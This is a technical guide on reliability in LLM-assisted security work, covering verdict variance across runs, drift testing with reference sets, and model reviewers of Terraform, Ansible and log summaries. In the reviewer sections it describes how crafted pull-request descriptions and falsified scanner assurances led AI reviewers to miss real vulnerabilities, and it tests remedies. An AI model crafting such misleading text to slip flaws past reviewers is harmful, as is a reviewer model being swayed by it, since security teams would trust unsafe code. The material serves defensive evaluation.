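In the same exercise, the checker should count claims that have become stronger, for example when a later report drops the word "possible". They have to compare each stage with the original log, not just with the previous summary.

Rewriting the summary fewer times reduces drift. If the model summarises ten segments separately and combines the summaries once, each fact goes through only two steps. If each step keeps 97% of the facts, 94% would remain at the end. The real figure would probably be lower, since the combining step has to compress ten summaries at once. Keeping event identifiers through every stage also helps, because whoever writes the weekly report can then look up an event such as e6 in the log.

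### Why the same log can produce two verdicts

A model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. If the model rates an event's severity as "low" with a probability of 60% and "high" with 40%, two runs will report different severities 48% of the time.

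An agent makes many such draws, because it also chooses which commands to run. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers who each repeated a security scan on unchanged code and got a different number of findings. If $\bar\kappa$ is the highest probability that any one decision comes out the same way twice, and a run has $L$ decisions, then

$$P(\text{two identical runs}) \le \bar\kappa^{\,L}$$

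With $\bar\kappa = 0.99$ and 100 decisions, the limit is 37%. Two runs can reach the same verdict through different decisions, so verdicts usually agree more often than this. The formula also shows why lowering the temperature helps less than taking decisions away from the model, for example by using fixed database queries for counts and times.

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, but the output can still vary. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In ordinary double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. The order can depend on the hardware, the serving software and the other requests the server is handling at the time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer follows from that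 token.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, twice with the same command on 25,282 general benchmark questions. The score changed on 1.3% of the questions, from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Different hardware or serving software changed the score on 2.4% to 2.8% of the questions. They also cite work on reasoning models in which such differences moved accuracy by up to 9%.

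### One hundred runs on the same alert

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) report the most direct measurement on security logs. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server. One set recorded an attacker scanning the server, guessing passwords and trying to get in, and the other contained no attack.

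In each run, the model first chose from a set of database queries and text searches. A second call summarised the results, and a third gave the verdict from that summary alone, so anything the summary left out couldn't affect the verdict. The third call could also ask for one more round of investigation. The researchers ran each of four small or older models 100 times on each set of logs. The last column is calculated from the published verdicts.

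| Model | Logs | Malicious | Benign | Uncertain | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Attack | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | Attack | 95 | 3 | 2 | 90% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Attack | 94 | 0 | 6 | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Attack | 81 | 4 | 15 | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | No attack | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No attack | 1 | 89 | 10 | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B | No attack | 1 | 85 | 14 | 74% |
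| Gemma 3 27B | No attack | 0 | 52 | 48 | 50% |

Eilertsen and colleagues call the results relatively consistent, which is fair for most rows, but Gemma's labels for the harmless logs were split almost evenly between "benign" and "uncertain". An analyst would close an alert labeled "benign" but investigate one labeled "uncertain".

GPT-5-mini gave the same result in every run, but it never reached a conclusion on the harmless logs, even though it requested a second round in 98 of the 100 runs. Repeated runs can reveal an inconsistent verdict, but they can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. In a simpler test without the investigation steps, Gemma called both sets of logs benign in every run, so it missed the attack 100 times.

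The 800 runs cover only two cases, one attack and one quiet period, so they give a good estimate of how much the verdict varies on those logs but a poor estimate of how much it would vary on a SOC's usual mix of alerts.

Jajodia and colleagues covered more kinds of investigation with far fewer runs. They repeated each task three times with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. The scores varied little overall, though GPT-4o's varied more on the harder tasks. The models sometimes used different commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could change the final answer.

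### How to report agreement

Suppose a system analyses one alert $m$ times and gives verdict $v$ in $n_v$ of the runs. Two useful measures are

$$\text{modal agreement} = \frac{\max_v n_v}{m}, \qquad \text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{\sum_v n_v(n_v - 1)}{m(m-1)}$$

Modal agreement is the share of runs with the most common verdict. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two different runs match, as in the table above. A third measure, the share of alerts on which all the runs agree, depends heavily on the number of runs. If a system gives the same verdict 90% of the time, three runs will all give that verdict 73% of the time, but ten runs only 35%. A report on agreement therefore has to include the number of runs.

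The measures can differ a good deal on the same data. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 coding prompts ten times each through pipelines that gave a security verdict, using Claude models up to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Modal agreement averaged 80.7%, but an average of only about 8 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict in all ten runs. The figures are per prompt, so differences in the generated code may account for some of the variation.

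Measured agreement also depends on how broad the categories are. *MARS* (2026) describes a malware-analysis system in which a model makes claims about a file and a fixed scoring rule turns them into a verdict. Across repeated calls, agreement was 91.8% on the exact label and 98.0% on whether to raise an alert. A SOC that acts only on the alert can ignore label changes that don't affect it. The scoring rule added no variation, since it reproduced the recorded verdict in all 9,456 cases when the researchers reran it on the saved records.

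Agreement can also look high because most items are easy, as in the earlier example for Cohen's kappa. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of Pillow, a Python image library, for vulnerabilities ten times. In each run, GPT-5-mini judged the same 8,115 suspicious places. It gave 93.1% of them the same verdict in all ten runs, and every run reported between 125 and 147 findings.

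The findings were much less stable. The ten runs reported 243 different findings in total, but only 56 (23%) appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one. Most of the 93.1% consists of places the model rejected every time. A SOC whose alerts are mostly harmless should therefore report agreement separately for the alerts that at least one run escalated.

Repeating the scan produced more findings, but with diminishing returns. On average, three runs produced 76% of the 243 findings and five produced 86%. Extra runs couldn't recover evidence that earlier steps had already discarded. Of 21 vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers later disclosed, only five were in places the model judged. A typical run reported one of the five, and all ten runs together reported four.

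Findings that recur across runs may deserve attention first. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), several models scanned JavaScript code five times. Of the findings that Snyk's own scanner also reported, 84.8% appeared in all five runs, compared with 13.7% of the other findings. Snyk sells that scanner, and findings it doesn't report aren't necessarily false. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern within single runs. Findings supported by several of the model's judgments in one run appeared in all ten runs 73.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for findings supported by only one.

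Average scores hide much of this variation. Mezzi and colleagues gave three models the same threat-intelligence tasks ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. When the models extracted facts from reports, the intervals around precision and recall were at most 0.02 wide. When they had to describe a hacking group from its name and a short description, the intervals were up to 0.06 wide, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro's recall for exploited vulnerabilities, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.25. Because these intervals describe averages over many reports, they can miss changes in individual reports. If a second run finds an extra vulnerability in one report but misses one in another, the average stays the same, but two security teams using different runs may install different patches.

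A model's detection rate can stay the same between runs while its individual results change. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on known vulnerabilities in four WordPress plugins, with five prompts and three runs each. Qwen 3.5 had a detection rate of 35% in every run, but the two Qwen models gave the same result in all three runs for only 50% of the combinations of prompt and plugin. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent at 95%, partly because it missed the same vulnerabilities each time.

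### What changed between June and September

Drift over time is harder to trace because several things can change at once. Suppose a system marked 10% of alerts as malicious in June and 5% in September. The provider may have replaced the model, a colleague may have edited the prompt, the log format may have changed, or there may have been fewer attacks. Only the last is not drift, because it is a real change in the evidence.

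*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Those models are out of date, and the result is weak evidence about security logs, but it showed that a service could change a great deal within three months under the same name. Vinay warns more generally that a new model version or new settings can break behaviour that used to be stable.

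A change in log format can look like a drop in attacks. The query in the previous section counts failed logins by looking for the word `Failure`. If a software update makes the server write `Failed` instead, the query returns zero, and the model may correctly report that it found no failed attempts. The verdict share then falls even if the attacks continue. Counting the entries that match none of the expected values would reveal the problem at once.

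To separate the causes, a team can replay stored June logs and change one thing at a time.

| Replay | What a different verdict points to |
|---|---|
| June logs, with June's model and prompt | Variation between runs, or a change in the service |
| June logs, with September's model and June's prompt | The model |
| June logs, with June's model and September's prompt | The prompt |
| June events in September's format, with June's model and prompt | The log format |
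| June events with September's model, prompt and format | A combination of changes |

The last row matters because a new prompt may work with the old model and fail with the new one. If none of the replays changes the verdicts by more than the usual variation between runs, the events have probably changed. People then have to investigate a sample of September's alerts to confirm this, because the system may not recognise a new kind of attack.

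### A reference set with 300 settled alerts

A team can measure drift by replaying a reference set through each version of its system. The set consists of past alerts with their original logs and the answers people reached by investigating them. Suppose a team has 300 alerts that all turned out to be real attacks. The old version misses 12 of them and the new version misses 24. You can't tell from these totals how many verdicts changed, so the team compares the versions case by case.

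| | New version caught it | New version missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught it | 271 | 17 |
| Old version missed it | 5 | 7 |

The two versions agree on 278 cases, which carry no information about which version is better. The other 22 do. If both versions were equally good, a changed verdict would be as likely to be a new catch as a new miss, like a fair coin. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 22 tosses would come out at least as unevenly as 17 to 5:

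$$p = 2 \sum_{i=17}^{22} \binom{22}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22} = \frac{2 \times 35{,}443}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 0.017$$

The factor of 2 counts uneven results in either direction. In Python, the calculation takes two lines:

```
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(17, 22).pvalue
```

A gap this large would arise by chance in about 1.7% of comparisons between equally good versions, so the new version is probably worse. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided test, which counts only results where the new version does worse and gives about 0.8% here. The one-sided test is more sensitive, but the team has to choose it before seeing the results.

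The miss rate rose from 4% to 8%, and an approximate 95% interval for the increase runs from 1 to 7 percentage points. The p-value doesn't measure the size of this increase, and the usual threshold of 0.05 is arbitrary. With 16 new misses and 6 new catches, $p$ would be 0.052, and the team would have nearly as much reason to worry. The team should read the 17 new misses whatever the p-value. If most of them involve stolen passwords, the team has found a specific fault.

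A fault in one alert type can be hard to see in the overall results, so Kübler and colleagues combine tests. One pools all the cases and works best when the whole system has become slightly worse. Another uses the largest drop in any single category and corrects for the number of categories. Without such a correction, a team that tests twenty alert types separately at the 0.05 level should expect about one false alarm.

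The choice of cases can also bias the result. Suppose the team keeps only 300 alerts, all of which the old version caught in an earlier run. If that version misses 4% of alerts at random, running it again will produce about 12 new misses and no new catches, because the set contains no earlier misses to correct. McNemar's test would then give $p \approx 0.0005$ for a system that hasn't changed. The team should select cases without regard to the old version's answers and make a new run of each version.

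Some test cases are more useful than others for detecting drift. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which its score never changed. Removing those questions shortened the test by almost half but kept most of the changes that appeared when they compressed the model. A SOC could use a shorter set of borderline alerts for frequent tests. It would still need the full set to estimate its miss rate, and it should never drop a severe type of attack just because the system has always caught it.

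As with GPT-5's 80 alerts without a false alarm, a perfect score leaves room for errors. If the true miss rate is $q$, the chance of no misses in 300 independent cases is $(1-q)^{300}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

A system that caught all 300 attacks in the set could still miss about 1 in 100. That upper limit applies only to attacks like those in the set, so it doesn't cover methods first used after the team collected the cases. The team also needs a set of harmless alerts to measure false alarms.

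### Pinned versions, replays and verdict shares

Pinning means asking the provider for one specific version of a model. Eilertsen and colleagues list one of their models as `claude-3-haiku-20240307`, which includes the release date. They list another only as GPT-5-mini, a name that could later refer to a newer version. To be able to repeat a run months later, a team should record the full identifier with every verdict, along with the version of the prompt, the settings, the queries and the log parser.

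A pinned model can still behave differently if the software that runs it changes. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B that scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. They suspect a bug in the serving software, because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same model with other software. Teams that host their own models need to pin the serving software too.

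Pinning also works only while the pinned version remains available. Jajodia and colleagues couldn't test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their newest exercises because it was no longer available to them after October 2025. A team that waits until the old version is gone can't run it alongside the new one. Storing the old version's answers to the reference set, preferably from several runs, preserves at least part of the comparison.

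Before each update, the team replays the reference set on both versions several times. Repeated runs of the old version show how much its verdicts vary without an update. If the new version passes, the team can run both versions on live alerts for a week or two, still relying on the old version's verdicts, while analysts review the alerts on which the two disagree. The same replay makes sense after a change to the prompt or the parser. Replaying a few reference cases every day can also reveal changes the provider didn't announce.

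Between updates, the simplest thing to monitor is the share of alerts that receive each verdict. If a system processes 1,000 independent alerts a week and normally marks 10% as malicious, that share would vary by chance between about 8% and 12% in most weeks. Real alerts come in bursts, so the normal range is wider, and a team should estimate it from its own history. Separate shares for each alert type and log source are more informative than one overall share.

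The share of alerts marked malicious can stay stable even when the system makes errors, because the errors can cancel out. In an invented example, the system marks 100 of 1,000 alerts as malicious in each of two months.

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Alerts marked malicious | 100 | 100 |
| Real attacks among them | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms among them | 10 | 30 |
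| Missed attacks | 10 | 30 |

A chart of the share of alerts given each verdict would stay flat while the number of missed attacks tripled. Analysts might notice the false alarms, because they investigate alerts marked malicious, but nobody investigates the 900 marked benign unless the team takes a random sample of them.

Finding a single missed attack in that sample doesn't prove that anything has changed. If analysts check 100 of the 900 benign alerts, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one missed attack in September, but they would also have had a 69% chance in June. They would need several such samples to see the increase, whereas replaying the reference set could show it in a day if the set contains the kinds of attack that the system has begun to miss.

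## Using a second model as reviewer

A reference set tests a system on old cases, but each new file and summary still needs checking. A model reviewer, a language model that checks output written by a person or another model, can read all of them. It doesn't depend on fixed rules, so it may catch insecure logic that a scanner would miss. But it can also miss faults, raise false alarms and repeat the writer's mistake.

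### What the reviewer receives

A reviewer can only find faults that are detectable from the material in its prompt.

| Material | Faults it can find in infrastructure code | Faults it can find in a log summary |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | An open port, a wildcard permission, a password in the file | A contradiction, a missing recommendation, a cause without evidence |
| The output and tool results | The same, plus scanner findings to confirm or reject | The same, plus counts and times that differ from a query result |
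| The output and its source (the request or the log) | A wrong account, a missing requirement, an extra resource | Swapped machines, a missing login, a severity that doesn't fit the events |

In the earlier reports bucket example, a reviewer with only the code can't detect that account 444455556666 belongs to a former contractor. If it also has the finance team's request, which includes the auditors' account number, it only has to compare the two numbers. It couldn't make that comparison if the request mentioned "our auditors" without a number.

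Similarly, a reviewer with only the SSH summary could point out that it omits whether a login from the attacker's address succeeded. To find the successful login to `deploy`, the reviewer would need the original log, not just the lines selected for the summariser.

Text that comes with the code can also influence the reviewing model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a study in which crafted pull-request descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from model reviewers. It also cites a test of 100 samples in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models. Leaving out the writer's description, at least at first, is an easy precaution.

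### Catch rates on Ansible and Puppet files

Firouzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of 430 complete scripts from GitHub. People had found a security weakness in 341 of them and none in the other 89. Both models are old, so their catch rates are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

The general prompt was "As a security expert, please analyze the code from a security perspective." With it, GPT-4o caught 42% of the weaknesses and Gemini caught 51%. A guided prompt told the model to identify the configuration tool, list that tool's typical weaknesses, and check both the code and the comments for them. It raised GPT-4o's catch rate to about 90% and Gemini's to about 67%.

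The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, so they may be off by one. Gemini's published rate for secrets in Ansible files is 25%, which is inconsistent with the other figures, so the table uses 55%, which is consistent with them.

| Weakness | Scripts | GPT-4o, general | GPT-4o, guided | Gemini, general | Gemini, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded secret | 154 | 63 | 143 | 99 | 131 |
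| Suspicious comment | 75 | 7 | 72 | 11 | 48 |
| Unencrypted connection | 44 | 36 | 41 | 30 | 11 |
| Empty password | 24 | 15 | 21 | 7 | 12 |
| No integrity check | 19 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Service open on all network interfaces | 13 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 9 |
| Administrator rights by default | 9 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Secrets and suspicious comments account for about 145 of GPT-4o's 160 extra catches. A suspicious comment is a note such as "TODO" that hints at unfinished or weak code. The guided prompt included a specific instruction to look at comments. This kind of improvement depends on the prompt's author knowing what to ask about.

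The guided prompt also made some results worse. Gemini caught 16 of the 27 unencrypted connections in Ansible files with the general prompt but none with the guided one. Both models got worse at spotting unnecessary administrator rights, and GPT-4o raised about 15 false alarms of this type while finding three real cases. There were only nine real cases in total, so the drop in catches is uncertain, but the false alarms are still a burden.

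The figures imply that GPT-4o's false alarms rose from about 17 to about 43, or one for every ten scripts. That looks tolerable in a test where 79% of the scripts had a weakness. But at the same rates, a team reviewing 1,000 files, 50 of them with a weakness, would get about 45 real catches and 100 false alarms.

The models did better on short code. On 169 insecure snippets from Stack Overflow, GPT-4o caught 80% and Gemini caught 71% with the general prompt. Part of the gap arises because the GitHub scripts contained suspicious comments, which both models usually missed, and the snippets did not. Without those comments, the GitHub figures would be about 52% and 62%. Firouzi and colleagues suggest that the variables and configuration data in complete scripts also make them harder to review.

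### Newer models on Terraform

In the University of Turku thesis *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, Bin Bari (2026) compared four newer models with three scanners on 56 repositories of Terraform code for AWS, containing 744 files. The prompt listed eight categories of fault, such as public storage, missing encryption and development settings in production. In a second test, the prompt also included similar code that people had already labelled secure or insecure.

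There were 86 faults to find. The false alarms are calculated from the published precision.

| Reviewer | Found | False alarms | Found with examples | False alarms with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tfsec | 79 | 81 | – | – |
| Checkov | 75 | 119 | – | – |
| Terrascan | 45 | 75 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 | 121 | 82 | 120 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44 | 93 | 74 | 162 |
| o4 Mini | 65 | 96 | 53 | 73 |
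| Devstral 2 | 47 | 122 | 58 | 113 |

The best model found about as many faults as the best scanner but raised more false alarms. The model's exact rank is unclear because tfsec has the higher detection rate in another table in the thesis, 94.2% against 92.9%. The count of Sonnet's false alarms may also be too low here, since Sonnet's published accuracy would fit a count closer to 150.

The labels came from a tfsec scan that people then checked. As Bin Bari points out, this may favour tfsec. It could also penalise the models, because a correct warning about a fault missing from the labels would count as a false alarm.

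With the examples in its prompt, GPT 5.1 found 30 more faults but raised 69 more false alarms, while o4 Mini raised fewer false alarms but missed more faults. Because the effect varies by model, adding examples to a reviewer's prompt requires a new test, even if the same examples helped another model.

Results by category are more useful for deciding whether to add a model to a scanner. Sonnet found more hard-coded secrets, overly broad outgoing network rules and development settings in production, while tfsec found more public storage and excessive permissions. They tied on missing encryption, missing logs and open incoming ports. Faults that only models caught included a hard-coded "test" environment and a subnet that gave its servers public addresses. Whether either is a mistake depends on what the system is for, so a person would still need to check with the owner.

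### Reviewing its own code in a separate pass

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested whether models recognise faults in their own code by giving faulty code back to the model that wrote it and asking for a security review. For each fault, a solver had found an input that would trigger it. The programs were in C and Python, and most of the faults were arithmetic errors that infrastructure code doesn't have.

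The models identified 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable (78.7%).

| Model | Recognised |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |

A separate review seems worthwhile even when the same model writes and reviews the code. Telling the models to write secure code helped much less than asking them to review it, lowering the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8% on the same set of requests. A model reviewing code for security can focus on that alone, while a model writing code also has to produce a working program.

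The result probably overstates how useful the reviews would be, because every program in this test was faulty. A model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%, so Mistral's perfect score could mean either that it reviewed the code carefully or that it flags everything. Testing it on repaired versions of the same programs as well would have shown which.

A comparison with scanners also needs care, because the 90 proven faults were selected by a tool from the company Blain and Noiseux run, and the selection favours arithmetic errors that the scanners are not designed to find. Semgrep and Bandit, which search for known patterns, caught only 2 of the 90, and CodeQL, a more thorough analyser, caught none.

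Each model reviewed only its own programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different model would have caught the 19 missed by the model that wrote them. The main argument for paying for a second model is that it might catch such misses.

### Reviewers accept a tool's assurances too easily

A reviewer that receives scanner results has to decide when to rely on them. In October 2026, Liu and Gao published the most careful test of this. They tested eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one.

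An analysis program generated notes about risky operations in each function. A note could be an assurance, such as "this index is checked before use", or an alarm that a check was missing. The researchers then falsified some notes. For a vulnerable function, they might claim that line 12 checks an index when line 12 is only `return -1;`. For a repaired function, they claimed that an existing check was missing. The model could disprove either claim by reading the code.

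True notes hardly helped. For the two configurations that received the full set, accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

False assurances were much more harmful than false alarms. One model, `deepseek-chat`, detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models in a later replication lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly, and for `deepseek-chat` they raised it from 67% to 79%. Its answers suggest that an alarm about a missing check led the model to look for the check and find it, while after an assurance it often did not look for one.

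Accuracy alone can hide this pattern. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable has little accuracy to lose to a false assurance. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

$$\Delta_{\text{assurance}} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{alarm}} = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})$$

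$$A = \Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}$$

They calculated the first shift on vulnerable functions and the second on repaired ones. If a model followed both kinds of false note equally, $A$ would be zero. Across the seven models in the replication, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average $A$ was 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). One of the seven, `kimi-k2.6`, didn't follow the pattern and flagged most functions regardless of the notes.

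The models could usually disprove a false assurance when asked directly. In a separate call that only checked the notes, `deepseek-chat` rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. When judging whole functions, it had disputed only 28% of the false assurances but 80% of the false alarms.

Liu and Gao then tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table gives the change in `deepseek-chat`'s detection of vulnerable functions with false assurances.

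| Remedy | Early trial | Test on new functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | 64% to 82% | 38% to 45%, could be chance |
| Quote the code before relying on a note | Up 11 points, could be chance | – |
| Print the source line that a note cites | No effect | – |
| Remove all assurances | No effect | – |
| Check notes in a separate call and hide the rejected ones | Up 6 points | – |
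| Check notes in a separate call and list the rejected ones | 59% to 72% | 54% to 66% |
| Give a verdict before seeing the notes | Up 5 points | – |
| Give a verdict first, then see checked notes | Up 6 points | – |

Only the separate check with a list of rejected notes still worked when tested on other functions. Rewording, which had initially looked like the best remedy, did not. With a second model, `qwen-plus`, the separate check raised detection from 78% to 84%, but this difference could be chance. The check also requires twice as many calls.

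The separate check rejected 45% of true warnings but only 2% of true assurances. A team that used it to delete "false" scanner findings could therefore lose many real ones. It is safer to use the check to question assurances and to leave the warnings in place.

Liu and Gao tested single functions with invented notes and mostly ran the models without extended reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ for infrastructure code. But the same situation can arise there. Checkov may correctly pass its rule against SSH from anywhere when port 22 is open to `10.0.0.0/8`, and a reviewer could take this to mean SSH access is properly restricted. A report with no failed checks is even more reassuring, but that reassurance is false if Checkov could not read the file.

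Removing passed checks from the prompt may not help, because removing assurances had no effect. Even a list without warnings could reassure the model. It is better for the model to review the code before it sees any scanner output, and then receive the findings with a list of files and resources that the scanner didn't check. In early trials with true notes, giving a verdict first improved `deepseek-chat`'s accuracy by 5 points, but Liu and Gao didn't confirm this on new functions.

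### Grading written reports

General measures of good writing leave out much of what analysts look for in a security report, so a reviewer needs more specific criteria. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, built a checklist for reviewing these reports at Panasonic Holdings. They started with 13 public guidelines on incident handling, then interviewed 15 practitioners, most of them SOC analysts or managers, about what makes a report good.

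Some of the checklist's criteria concern decisions, such as whether the conclusion is clear, the next steps are specific and prioritized, and the business impact is explained. Others concern the technical account, such as whether it states its assumptions and considers what the affected machine is used for. Okada and colleagues' system, MESSALA, has a model grade a report against the checklist and write feedback. In their January 2026 study, they report that its ratings matched veteran practitioners' views better than existing model-based methods did, and that practitioners found its comments more actionable.

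MESSALA takes the report as its input, so a good grade doesn't establish that the report is true. The SSH summary would probably lose marks for recommending "none" after an attack. But if the writer added a sensible recommendation and a paragraph on business impact, the grade could rise even though the summary still omitted the successful login. A checklist review is useful for improving a report after someone has checked its claims against the log.

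A model's agreement with people can also vary a lot between criteria. While building GenIaC-SecBench, Shaw compared a model judge's ratings of the benchmark's scenarios with the consensus of three cloud-security practitioners. Because the ratings were of scenarios, the results don't measure how well a model reviews code.

| Criterion | Agreement with the human consensus (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Realistic scenario | 0.795 |
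| Invented services or features | 0.640 |
| Relevance as a security test | 0.489 |
| Coherent architecture | 0.177 |

Kappa gives partial credit for near misses on every criterion except invented services or features. The judge's architecture score matched the consensus exactly only 27.8% of the time. The practitioners often disagreed with one another too, so some of the low agreement may reflect vague criteria as much as a poor judge.

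Shaw concludes that model judges are usable for checking facts but not for assessing architecture. The evidence on fact-checking is thin. The judge matched the consensus on invented features 94.4% of the time. Both that figure and the 27.8% fit a sample of 18 scenarios, or a multiple of 18. A kappa of exactly 0.640 would result if one side flagged one of 18 scenarios and the other flagged the same one plus one more. If the sample was that small, the kappa depends on one or two cases.

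### Where a second model adds information

A model reviewer is most useful when it has relevant information that the earlier checks didn't use, such as the original request or the whole log. A second model given the same code and prompt may still help, but it is more likely to repeat the same errors.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of faults. If their misses are independent, 9% of the faults get past both:

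$$(1 - 0.7) \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.09$$

If both reviewers always miss the same faults, 30% of faults get past them and the second reviewer adds nothing. Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between, and you can't work out where from their individual catch rates.

The writer's and reviewer's errors are likely to coincide in several situations:

- Both rely on the same wrong source, such as an old file with the contractor's account number.
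- Both lack the same fact, such as which machine should have SSH access.
- A name is misleading. In Anand and colleagues' study of attack logs, most of the false alarms that several models shared relied heavily on names.
- The reviewer reads the writer's explanation and accepts it as evidence.

Choosing a reviewer from a different vendor doesn't directly address any of these problems. It may help with habits specific to one model, but the models that accepted false assurances in Liu and Gao's replication came from several vendors. Shaw also cites research that found models prefer text they wrote themselves, which is a reason to use a different model to grade reports.

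### Testing a reviewer on planted faults

Liu and Gao's pairs are a good pattern for a team's own test. The team takes 40 files that its engineers have already checked and makes a copy of each with one planted fault. The reviewer then judges all 80 files, unlabeled and in random order.

The faults should include some that no scanner would find:

- an outside account number in place of the correct one
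- an address range that is valid but too wide
- a second bucket that has lost its encryption
- a role that gives an outside account indirect access to sensitive files

For log summaries, the team can start with a correct summary and remove an important event, change a count or swap the attacker and the target. The reviewer gets the same log with both versions.

A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault, since a complaint about something else in the file won't lead anyone to it. Scoring by pair is also informative. The reviewer gets a pair right if it catches the fault in one version and doesn't report that fault in the other. These invented results show the difference:

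| Reviewer | Faults caught | Clean files flagged | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| B | 32 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

Reviewer A has the higher catch rate but flags most files whether or not they have the fault, so Reviewer B would be more useful in most teams. Reviewer B's true catch rate is uncertain, because 32 out of 40 gives a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 90%. Results for a single type of fault, with perhaps ten cases, are even less certain.

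The team can make the test more realistic by placing a scanner report with no failed checks beside some of the faulty files, which measures how easily the reviewer accepts assurances. It can also repeat the test a few times, because verdicts can change between runs. The team should add real errors that its writing model has made, because a reviewer may do worse on those than on planted faults that people thought of.

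If the team tries several prompts, it needs to set aside some files for a final test. Liu and Gao's reworded notes gained 18 points on the functions used to choose the remedy, but about 8 on functions kept separate. A team that tries ten review prompts on 40 files and keeps the best prompt could easily see a similar drop on new files.

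## How well people catch the errors, and how to arrange their review

Planted faults can test human reviewers as well as models. Two searches of recent research papers found no experiment in which people reviewed AI-generated infrastructure code or log summaries containing known errors, though a wider search might find one. Until one is found, teams have no published rate for how often engineers catch errors in model-written Terraform, or how often analysts catch them in a model's log summary.

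None of the nearest studies measures how well people catch errors in AI-generated infrastructure code or security-log summaries. Some follow people doing this kind of work but have no answer key, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Others have an answer key but cover a different task, such as judging images of tissue. *TerraProbe* had people judge model-written Terraform repairs, but used their judgments to assess the repairs, not the people.

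Shaw cites older user studies in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident about it. The studies don't give a catch rate, because the developers were writing code rather than looking for faults in a finished file. They are still a reason to have someone besides the person who prompted the model review the code.

### Accepting wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

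Research on automation bias distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

The SSH summary from the earlier sections could cause both kinds of error. An analyst makes an error of commission by filing the alert as low severity because the summary rates it low, and an error of omission by never asking whether a login succeeded because the summary doesn't mention one. A code reviewer who approves SSH access from `10.0.0.0/8` because Checkov reported nothing also makes an error of omission.

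Errors of commission are easier to measure. Researchers ask people to judge a case alone and then with advice, and count how often a correct answer becomes a wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice, though they still did better overall with the AI than without it. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

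Half of the estimates had a time limit. The limit made these errors larger but not more frequent, and the experts relied more on the AI when time was short. Experts with more professional experience relied on it less.

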